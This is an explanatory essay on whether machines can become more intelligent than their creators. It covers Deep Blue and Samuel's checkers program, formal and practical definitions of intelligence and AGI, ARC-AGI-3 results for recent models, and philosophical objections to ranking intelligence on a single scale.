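# Can a machine become more intelligent than its creators? Definitions of intelligence and the limits of computing power

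## What does it mean for a machine to surpass its creators?

Whether a machine can become more intelligent than its creators is an old question in artificial intelligence (AI) that also involves philosophy, physics and economics. The answer depends on what intelligence is, whether a machine can do more than its builders and data put into it, and how much computing power the world can supply. Machines have been surpassing their creators at single skills for more than sixty years.

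Chess is the familiar example of a machine surpassing its creators. In February 1996 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, lost one game to IBM's computer Deep Blue but won the match 4–2. Three weeks later a journalist asked the IBM team whether any of them had beaten their machine. The programmer Joseph Hoane replied, "Any cheap commercial program can thrash me" (Horgan, *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*). He had seen Murray Campbell, the team's best player, beat Deep Blue's predecessor only once in their careers.

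Elo ratings can be used to estimate the gap in chess strength between Campbell and the machine he helped build. A player rated D points below an opponent can expect 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) points per game. Campbell's rating peaked at around 2200, according to MDWiki's *Murray Campbell*, and the team wanted the machine to play at about 2800, Kasparov's level. Against an opponent of that strength, Campbell at his best could have expected about three points from a hundred games. In May 1997 an improved Deep Blue won the rematch with Kasparov.

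Nobody on the Deep Blue team found it paradoxical that a machine could play chess better than its makers. Yet many people who accept this about chess resist the same claim about intelligence as a whole, and the engineers themselves were careful not to overstate their result. Their manager, Chung-Jen Tan, told Horgan that the project was not AI at all, because the team had reduced chess to calculation. Campbell thought that chess had no bearing on whether computers can think. Deep Blue did establish that a maker's own skill does not limit the machine's, at least where the maker can write down the rules and the goal.

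### Programs written by hand and models that learn

Deep Blue was largely written by hand. It searched through sequences of possible moves and replies, scored the resulting positions using criteria people had chosen, and picked the move that led to the best score against the opponent's strongest replies. The 1997 version examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second. Campbell recalled in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that grandmasters played against the machine to find its weaknesses, then tried to describe each one to the engineers so that someone could fix it.

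A trained model comes by its behaviour differently. Arthur Samuel of IBM described an early example in 1959, a program for checkers. Exploring every line of play in that game would involve perhaps 10⁴⁰ choices of moves, which Samuel reckoned would take 10²¹ centuries even at three choices per billionth of a second. So the program looked a few moves ahead and scored what it found there with a sum:

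score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f measures a feature of the board, such as which side has more pieces, and each w is a weight that sets how much the feature counts. The weights are now called the model's *parameters*, though Samuel used that word for the features. He gave the program a list of features that he knew was redundant and incomplete, and the program learned the weights from experience, partly by playing both sides of the board. Within eight or ten hours of machine time, it learned to play better than he did. Samuel set the sign of the piece-advantage term by hand. He noted that with the sign reversed, the program could only have learned to play "give-away" checkers better and better.

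Today's large models are neural networks, which extend the idea to billions of parameters and also learn their own features. Samuel knew of this approach and set it aside. The networks engineers could build in 1959 were so much smaller than those in animals that he saw "a long way to go" before they became practical.

Training a model means adjusting its parameters in small steps until its output improves by some measure. In learning by imitation, the measure is how closely the output matches human examples, called the *training data*. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word in a text, and training adjusts the parameters to make the word the author actually wrote more probable. *Reinforcement learning* needs no examples to copy. The system receives rewards for its actions, such as winning a game or writing code that passes its tests, and training makes the actions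 that earned more reward more likely. Developers of language models commonly use imitation first and then reinforcement learning. The distinction matters because a perfect imitator would seem to stop at the level of the people it imitates, while a reward for winning sets no limit at human level.

Training uses *compute*, the amount of calculation. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP per second measures a machine's speed. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of words (strictly, word fragments) in the data. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per word when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out the correction.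 A small model with a billion parameters and 20 billion words of training data therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would finish in about 33 hours.

### Which creators?

The word "creators" can mean the design team, which is the easiest group to beat. Arthur Samuel designed his checkers program alone, and beating him did not make it a strong player by the standards of the game. *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* shows this by analyzing a game that the program won against the checkers player Robert Nealey. Near the end, the program made a terrible blunder that should have let Nealey escape with a draw, but Nealey misread the position and blundered in return.

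Much of a trained model's know-how comes from the people who wrote its training data. The engineers behind a language model may know no organic chemistry; the model's ability in that subject comes from chemists whose writing went into the data. It is not very surprising that such a model holds more knowledge than its designers, since a library does too. It would be far more striking if the model did better chemistry than the best of those chemists. Even Deep Blue had creators who contributed knowledge of the subject. Campbell told Scientific American that his own chess expertise was less useful than one might think, and in the later stages the team relied on grandmasters, especially Joel Benjamin, who also chose many of the machine's openings.

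The creators may also be humanity as a whole, in which case two claims are easy to confuse. A machine might outdo each person individually, including every specialist in their own field, or it might outdo everyone working together with their institutions and computers. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, means the second when he speaks of "superintelligence", which Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, describes as AI smarter than all humans combined. In 1996, Tan drew a similar distinction but placed the group on the machine's side. He saw the match as one person using a brain against many people using a tool.

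### Surpass them at what?

It is often clear whether a machine has surpassed people at a single task. In chess, the best programs are far stronger than any person. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, is rated 2840 and peaked at 2882, according to ChessStats' *Carlsen, Magnus*. The best program in one of the lists in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) is rated 4101. The gap between these ratings doesn't measure the program's lead over Carlsen, because Elo ratings only measure differences among players who meet, and the programs on that list play only one another, in a variant of chess with shuffled starting positions. Success at one task also proves little about others. Deep Blue, which had chess built into its special-purpose chips, beat the world champion but would have failed a test in any other subject.

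A machine might instead surpass people across most tasks, but this definition must specify which tasks count and whose performance sets the standard. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans can" exhibit, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. By that definition, Hassabis judged the systems of January 2026 to be nowhere near AGI, while Altman held that the field was already moving past human level. In Kahn's account of the dispute, both were discussing much the same generation of technology, so at least part of their disagreement must be about the definition.

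Breadth is also hard to infer from a handful of results. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper, argues that we should expect a very capable AI to fail occasionally at tasks that look obvious, and that such failures alone do not disprove outstanding general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a brilliant result on one kind of task does not guarantee ability on another. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and beat the video game Pokémon FireRed, but then scored badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the failure to the settings used to run the model. Once the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history, it solved all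 six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

ARC-AGI-3 is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems with one another and sometimes with people. It tests the ability to learn new tasks. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error. The ARC Prize Foundation, which made the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 percent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average.

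By this measure, a machine learned unfamiliar games faster than the typical person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* nonetheless does not call the model AGI, a term the foundation reserves for a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals, unlike much of life. The score also depended on the *harness*, the software that feeds a model its observations and stores its notes. Astra's best score was 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features, and 62.7 percent with the plain one that the foundation uses to compare companies. The 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000, whereas the human participants received roughly $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

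*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100 percent with OpenAI's memory features and 70.3 percent without them. By then, AI systems had also helped to prove famous open conjectures in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. The foundation is now preparing a test of whether models can come up with genuinely new ideas, where it believes a gap remains.

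### Three doubts

Some critics think the question itself is confused. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who conceded in 1923 that intelligence, as a measurable capacity, is simply what the tests test. Experts have since proposed about seventy definitions, but Brock argues that none of this work justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. Interviewed by Arnold (2026) in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, the philosopher Tim Crane also finds the idea of intelligence problematic. If there is no scale of intelligence, "more intelligent than its creators" may have no definite meaning. Machines and people can still be compared on particular tasks, however, and a machine that beat everyone at every task anyone named would have surpassed people in a sense that doesn't require a scale.

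Another objection accepts the comparison but holds that a made thing cannot contain more than went into it. In its modern form, the argument is that a model that learns from average human work should turn out average. The programmer known as geohot believed this until recently, on the grounds that "the data is mid by construction, therefore the model is mid." In *AI is Now Smarter than Me*, geohot (2026) retracts this view and calls the argument dumb. He says GPT-6.2 Astra now often writes a better small block of code than he would, and another model is better than he is at writing low-level routines for graphics chips, which is close to his main work. This is one expert's testimony about his own trade, without a controlled comparison. It counts against the simple version of the argument but doesn't explain where the extra ability came from.

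The last doubt is that computing power will reach a limit before machines get very far. The Deep Blue team was already arguing about this in 1996. When Horgan asked whether there was any upper bound to what computers could do, Hoane replied that they kept doubling in speed every 18 months. Campbell objected that no storage device can be smaller than an electron, that no electron can travel faster than light, and that exponential growth would obviously not last another 10,000 years. Hoane answered that twenty years earlier he could have made up a limit too, on how many devices fit into a given space. Tan expected software advances to continue the progress where hardware stalled, and found it hard to say where the limit would be. Software is now central to the dispute because AI systems have begun to help write the programs behind their successors. Many in the field expect this feedback loop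 to produce a sudden take-off in ability, but Naam (2026) argues for doubting this in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

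## How can intelligence be measured so that a machine could score above people?

IQ tests are a poor basis for measuring a machine that might be smarter than people, because an IQ score ranks a person against other people. Psychologists scale the results so that the average is 100, and in the United States they usually set the standard deviation at 15. On that scale, the top scorer among eight billion people would get about 195, and a score of 250 would have no clear meaning. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted an absolute measure for machines instead, because some machines might perform many orders of magnitude better than others and the group that sets the average would change with every advance in technology.

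Researchers have proposed several other definitions of machine intelligence. Some allow scores far above the human level. Others treat the human level as the maximum, so a machine could surpass every person without its score showing it.

### An average over all possible tasks

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and looked for what they had in common. They settled on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

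Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ, and the result is the *universal intelligence* of the agent π.

The agent is whatever takes the test, which could be a program or a person pressing buttons. The environment is everything the agent deals with, including the rule for giving rewards, so each environment has its own goal. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent earns a dollar for correctly guessing how many heads will come up. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one every time, but a good agent would notice if they were biased and change its guess. Chess fits the same framework with more complicated rules.

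V(π, μ) is the expected total reward that agent π collects in environment μ. The formula includes only environments in which this total cannot exceed 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1. A computer must also be able, at least in principle, to simulate each environment.

K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A trillion random digits almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list will produce it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each additional bit, so simple environments count for more than complex ones.

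Some weighting of this kind is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. IQ tests already rely on this principle. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

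Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

| Environment | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 1/2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Middle | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Most complex | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.5625** | **0.65** |

Agent A scores 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.1125 = 0.5625, and agent B scores 0.45 + 0.175 + 0.025 = 0.65. B wins even though A does far better in the most complex environment. If the weights were reversed, so that the most complex environment counted for 1/2 and the simplest for 1/8, A would win by 0.675 to 0.3875.

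Deep Blue would score very low on this measure. It plays chess extremely well, but chess is a complicated environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue does badly in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learning program that records which actions have led to reward after which observations, usually repeats the best one and occasionally tries another at random.

The highest possible score belongs to a theoretical agent called AIXI, which Hutter had described earlier. AIXI begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives simpler ones a higher initial probability. It updates these probabilities as observations come in. Before each action, it works through every possible future under every hypothesis and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity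 in general, and the planning alone would take an impossible amount of calculation. Programs that approximate it exist, but Genewein, Franklin and colleagues note in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing compute to achieve steady gains in intelligence.

No one knows where people would fall on the scale. A person should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialized for processing input from the human senses, and Legg and Hutter wondered whether people might score no higher than some learning algorithms. The definition does imply that people fall short of the maximum, probably by a lot, because they forget, miscalculate and miss regularities that AIXI would exploit. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, place the median human, superintelligence and AIXI on a single continuum, with AIXI at the far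 end.

The main problem with the measure is that its ranking depends on the weights, as it did for agents A and B, and the weights depend on an arbitrary choice of *reference machine*, the idealized computer that runs the programs. A program's length varies with this choice. The effect on Kolmogorov complexity itself is limited, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs for one machine into programs for another. In 2007 Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple reference machines to have only a minor effect on the scores of highly intelligent agents.

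Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect can be. It proved that an AIXI defined on one reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another, while any computable strategy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitably chosen machine. One construction takes a fixed strategy, possibly a poor one, and a reference machine that gives a very high weight to a world in which any departure from that strategy ends all rewards forever. An AIXI that starts from this machine will stick to the strategy as long as it expects even a little reward from it, so it never learns that it could have departed safely. Leike and Hutter conclude that the intelligence score is "entirely subjective". Their reference machines are contrived, and a sensible researcher would avoid them, but no one has found a principled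 way to identify the right one.

Simple environments also dominate the score on any ordinary reference machine. An environment that takes 30 bits to describe has a weight of about one billionth. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score. This is a problem for comparing machines with their creators, because a full description of chemistry or law would surely take far more than 100 bits, so a machine could outdo everyone in both subjects and barely raise its score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used to justify the weights.

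The formula is therefore better for showing that an intelligence scale can extend past human scores than for ranking a particular machine against people.

### Matching an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that can be calculated in practice. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The test follows the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of statistical work on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. It covers ten of the broad abilities into which the theory divides intelligence, leaving out physical ones such as motor skill and touch, and each contributes up to 10 percent of the total.

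| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, clear prose, correct usage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and updating a short list | 2% | 4% |
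| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new facts and experiences | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently without inventing them | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores are now more than a year old. Hendrycks and colleagues list only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still takes its machine scores from the 2025 table.

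Newer scores would not settle whether a machine had surpassed people, because the scale stops at the human level. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI later constructed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, but the system that did so could not have scored higher than GPT-5 in mathematics. A machine that scored 100 percent overall might equal one highly proficient adult or surpass all such adults by any margin. Hendrycks and colleagues capped the scale at the human level because they wanted to know when AI reaches it. They remark that the systems of 2025 were narrower than educated people overall but far smarter at some specific tasks, and the score measures only the narrowness.

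The total also depends on how the scores for each ability are combined. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts it as a strength that the list of abilities comes from a theory that the definition's proponents cannot revise to suit themselves, but notes that they still had to choose the weights and the rule for combining the scores. For instance, if knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted for 20 percent each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40 percent equally, GPT-5's total would rise from 57 to 74 percent.

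Adding up the scores for separate abilities may be the wrong way to combine them. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest components limit its power. If the weakest ability alone set the score, GPT-5 would get zero because it cannot store new memories. They acknowledge that a system could reach 90 percent on their scale and still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

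Tests made for people may not measure the same thing when a machine takes them. Legg and Hutter raised this problem in 2007 about an earlier proposal to give machines standard psychological tests. Such tests assume that the subject is not just a collection of special-purpose programs for answering IQ questions. This is a safe assumption about a person, but a machine made up of such programs might get a respectable IQ and be useless at everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues address a milder form of the problem. A model that cannot store memories can reread a very long record of earlier work each time, and a model that recalls facts unreliably can search the web. These workarounds hide the model's weaknesses in many practical tasks, so their test tries to check each ability separately.

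### Outperforming people at their work

AI companies often care more about what a system can do than about whether its abilities resemble ours. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system must therefore exceed human performance to qualify, but the definition provides no scale for measuring how far beyond that threshold it goes. The threshold will also shift, because the work people are willing to pay for will change as machines take over more of it.

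Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed five levels of performance in *Levels of AGI* (2023). An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. To reach the next three levels, a system must perform at least as well as 50, 90 and 99 percent of skilled adults, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. They grade breadth separately, so a chess program can be both superhuman and narrow.

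The top level on Morris's scale is for machines that surpass every individual, but the scale cannot measure how far ahead a machine is. A system slightly better than the best person and one a thousand times better would both be at the top level. Percentiles always have this limit, for the same reason that IQ does.

The top level also compares the machine with individuals, whereas its creators might be a large organization or humanity as a whole. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter standard for superintelligence. The machine must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only technology that existed in 2010. Otherwise, they could in theory match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer. No one could run this contest as described, but superintelligence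 in this sense requires much more than being smarter than a clever person. A system that worked at expert level in every field, and no higher, would fall between their AGI and their superintelligence.

The best-known definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described it in *Superintelligence* (2014) as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He distinguished three forms. A *speed* superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing organization. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

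Speed is the easiest of these to measure. A machine that did a mathematician's year of work in a day, to the same standard, would outscore the mathematician on any timed test and tie on an untimed one. Digital systems can also readily gain collective intelligence, because an operator can copy a trained model along with everything it has learned. More copies would not make any one of them more intelligent, as Genewein and colleagues point out, but a large organization of them might be much more capable than its members. Quality is harder to measure, and some philosophers doubt that there is a single scale on which one mind could be so much smarter than another.

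### Learning new things efficiently

Most of these definitions measure what a system can already do. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is poor evidence of intelligence, since developers can give a system almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring *skill-acquisition efficiency*, or how little experience a system needs to master a new task, given what it already knows. An example from Legg and Hutter illustrates the difference. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

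Legg and Hutter agree that adaptability matters but leave the efficient use of computing resources out of their definition. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would consider its smaller brain a reason to call it more intelligent. Their formula still gives higher scores to agents that learn from few observations, because slow learners miss rewards while they learn.

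Under Chollet's definition, a machine could score above people by needing less experience than any human to learn the same thing. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which players have to discover the controls and the goal for themselves, attempts to test this directly. The benchmark's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists several resources that an intelligent system might minimize, including data, time, computing power and risk. The benchmark uses a single proxy for all of them, the number of actions a player takes in a game it has never seen, and does not count thinking between moves.

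There are 135 games, 25 of them public. Each presents a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. To keep learned knowledge from helping, the designers used no letters, numbers or recognizable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". The games rely on ideas people grasp very early in life, such as objects that persist and collide, simple geometry, gravity, and characters that pursue goals. The designers also rejected any level that a player pressing keys at random would solve more than once in 10,000 tries, apart from the easy opening levels that serve as tutorials.

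The score for a level compares the number of actions the player took, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

level score = (h / a)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a player who takes 20 gets 25 percent, and one who takes 100 gets 1 percent. If the ratio of the baseline to the player's actions were not squared, the player who took 20 would get 50 percent, which the designers considered too generous. Later levels count for more because they require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

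This helps to explain the very low scores when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.5 percent. A player would score about the same by finishing only the tutorial level of every five-level game, using just under four times as many actions as a human. Scores then rose quickly, to 7.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, GPT-6 Astra nearly reached the maximum score in the better of its two set-ups.

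Since the preview, the human baseline in these scores has changed from the second-best player on each level to the median player among those who completed it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the old baseline depended partly on luck, because in at least one level an early choice made without enough information could prevent a player from finishing in the fewest possible actions. The foundation also let players earn some extra credit for beating the baseline on one level, to offset a poor result on another. Together the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point for both people and machines. But a machine that reaches the human level now matches a more ordinary performance, rather than one close to the best in a small group.

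Even the new baseline is higher than it sounds, because each level's median excludes people who got stuck on that level. The foundation describes the games as 100 percent solvable by humans, which means that at least two people completed each game, usually out of about ten who tried. In its data for the 25 public games, people completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, so it usually beat the typical successful player, who was probably better than the typical person. The comparison doesn't show how Astra would fare against the best players.

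The official score has a ceiling as well. A player gets no further credit on a level once its efficiency is 1.15 times the baseline, and the total for a game cannot exceed 100 percent. Astra needed about half as many actions as the baseline on average, but only the raw action counts show this. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72, so the score no longer shows much about which of them learns fastest. It still picks out weaker models that look strong on older tests, such as Inkling 2 Small, which got 96.5 percent on the first ARC-AGI benchmark and 2.55 percent on this one.

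### How much did GPT-6 Astra's result show?

OpenAI's memory features account for most of the gap between Astra's 62.7 and 99.9 percent. In the plain set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize tested Astra at six reasoning settings. Astra scored at least 96.7 percent at every setting with OpenAI's software, and between 17.5 and 62.7 percent in the plain set-up.

It is debatable which figure is the fairer comparison with people. Human players remember what they were thinking a move ago, so it would be odd to test them without that ability. But *ARC-AGI-3* gives a good reason for caution about special software. With one research team's software, or harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another, so the skill in such cases may belong to the engineers. OpenAI's memory features are general tools, not made for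 these games, which makes the 99.9 percent more impressive, but ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with the plain set-up.

Astra also cost roughly ten times as much per game as the human participants. Its best run came to about $340 per game across the 55 games in the test set. The participants' pay works out at roughly $35 per completed game, based on the completion rate for the public games. Most of that pay is for people's time, and the energy their brains use costs far less. These costs don't affect a score based only on actions, but a broader measure of efficiency would have to include them.

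Astra's prior knowledge is a more serious difficulty. Chollet defines intelligence by how much experience a system needs given what it already knows, but the number of actions measures only the experience gained during the game. People start the test with evolved instincts and decades of life experience, while Astra starts it after training on far more text than anyone could read. There is no agreed way to measure this prior knowledge on a common scale and correct for it.

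The foundation restricted the games to basic ideas about objects and space to reduce this problem, but it had already seen prior training undermine a similar restriction. While checking Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier puzzle benchmark, its staff noticed that the model used the benchmark's numbering of colours, though the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the numbering. They took this as strong evidence that ARC puzzles were well represented in the model's training. A developer can also have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train on the solutions. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation kept most of the games private and made them deliberately different from the public ones. This rules out simple memorization of the answers, but it does not show how much of Astra's speed comes from an ability to learn anything quickly and how much comes from long practice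 with games and puzzles in general.

ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. Instead, it found that once a leading model works out the rules, it generally needs about as many actions as people do. Astra wrote itself short notes in an improvised, algebra-like notation, recording where objects were and which moves should come next.

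The foundation still does not call Astra AGI, because the games cover only a small part of what people can learn. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the remaining gap between AI and human-level intelligence as a moving target that requires new benchmarks as AI improves. Tests designed around what people still do better are a sensible way to find out what machines lack, but they are badly suited to measuring how far machines have surpassed people in other areas.

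### Tests that are harder than their authors

The practical tests above stop near the human level partly because people wrote them. Examiners normally have to know the answers, and it is hard to write a fair question that no one can solve. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) avoids this problem by starting with the answer.

The test consists of sequences to continue, like those in IQ tests. An early version from 1998 used letters. In the sequence *a, a, z, c, y, e, x*, the next letter is *g*, because two sequences alternate, one running backwards through the alphabet and the other skipping every second letter. In the new version, a language model invents a rule in plain English, such as "the first letter of the chemical symbol of each element". Another model follows the rule to produce the sequence, which begins *H, H, L, B, B, C, N*. The rule is easy to follow but can be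 very hard to work out from the sequence.

Each item must then pass two more checks. The first is a search for other rules, about as simple, that fit the visible terms but continue the sequence differently. If any exist, the sequence needs more terms. In the second, a small model gets the visible terms and a hint, and must produce the right continuation. The model might never have found the rule alone, but its success with the hint confirms that the answer follows.

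The hint also provides the measure of difficulty. The lower the probability the small model assigns to the hint after reading the sequence, the more bits the hint counts as. A probability of 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits. The measure adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps the model takes to reach the answer. Each additional bit doubles the work for a solver who searches through possible hints in the best general order. Human ability doesn't limit the scale, and researchers can place an item on it before anyone has solved it.

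Hernández-Orallo generated 151 items and kept the 51 that passed every check made with Qwen3-14B, a small model. Twelve language models were then tested on these items. Their success fell as the calculated difficulty rose, with a strong rank correlation of −0.79 across all the results. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an estimated success rate below one third from 190 bits upwards, and the hardest item measured 380 bits. Checks using a much weaker model therefore helped certify questions that the strongest model would usually get wrong, although only a few items were at the top of the range.

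The test covers only sequences, so it is narrower than general intelligence, and its rules draw mainly on English-language and Western culture. It also shares a weakness with Legg and Hutter's formula, because the number of bits depends on the reference machine, here the small model. With Phi-4 instead, the hardest certified item measured 187 bits, which left almost no room above GPT-5.6 Sol. All twelve examinees were language models, so the results do not yet show where people would fall on the scale.

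## Is there such a thing as more-than-human intelligence?

Some critics, including Brock and the philosopher Tim Crane, doubt that intelligence comes in amounts at all, so no measure of it will satisfy them. The physicist David Deutsch objects instead that human minds can already understand anything that can be understood, which would mean that no machine could understand something humans cannot.

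### Intelligence as a term of evaluation

Crane compares the word "intelligent" to "moral" and "rational". We use it to judge how well someone has done a task that involves thinking, and since people can think badly, not all thinking is intelligent. In his September 2026 interview with Arnold, Crane argues that intelligence therefore has no hidden nature for scientists to discover. They can study what human minds can do, but whether a performance counts as intelligent depends on the context. Someone who is poor at mathematics and logic may have sharp insight into other people, and we call that intelligence too. Crane considers it a narrow stipulation to reserve the word for whatever IQ tests measure.

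He concludes that no single scale of intelligence runs from a bacterium at the bottom to the philosopher David Chalmers at the top. He thinks this also refutes Bostrom's idea of superintelligence and the idea of a "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence is supposed to accelerate beyond ours, because both rely on an ill-defined concept.

The argument does not support so strong a conclusion. "Good at chess" is also an evaluative term, yet Kasparov was undoubtedly better at chess than Campbell. And Bostrom's definition compares performance domain by domain, which does not require a total score. Suppose only three abilities matter, and we could score a person and two imaginary machines on each of them out of ten.

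| Ability | Person | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Writing | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Understanding people | 8 | 9 | 3 |

Machine A ties with the person at writing and is better at everything else, so it comes out ahead however we weight the abilities, unless only writing counts. We can tell this from which one is better in each row, without using the numbers. Mathematicians say that A's profile *dominates* the person's.

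Whether machine B outscores the person depends on the weights. With equal weights, B wins by an average of 7.33 to 7. If understanding people counts for half and the other abilities for a quarter each, the person wins by 7.25 to 6.25. No further fact about B or the person would determine which weights to use, so in this case Crane is right that there is no answer to who is more intelligent overall.

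Dominance is a demanding standard because a single exception breaks it, and a longer list of abilities makes an exception more likely. If we split writing into sonnets, contracts and letters of condolence, the person may write better letters than the machine. Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains" allows for a few exceptions, but someone then has to decide how many are acceptable and how much they matter. Superintelligence therefore has borderline cases, but a machine that beat everyone at 990 out of 1,000 varied tasks, and lost narrowly at the other ten, would clearly qualify on almost any weighting.

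Crane also doubts that AI systems have minds. He accepts Arnold's summary of his argument: a mind needs a single point of view, but hundreds of thousands of people can prompt the same model at once and get text that expresses many different perspectives. If only minds can be intelligent, a machine without one could never be more intelligent than we are, though it could still produce better proofs, designs and plans.

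### Strange intelligence

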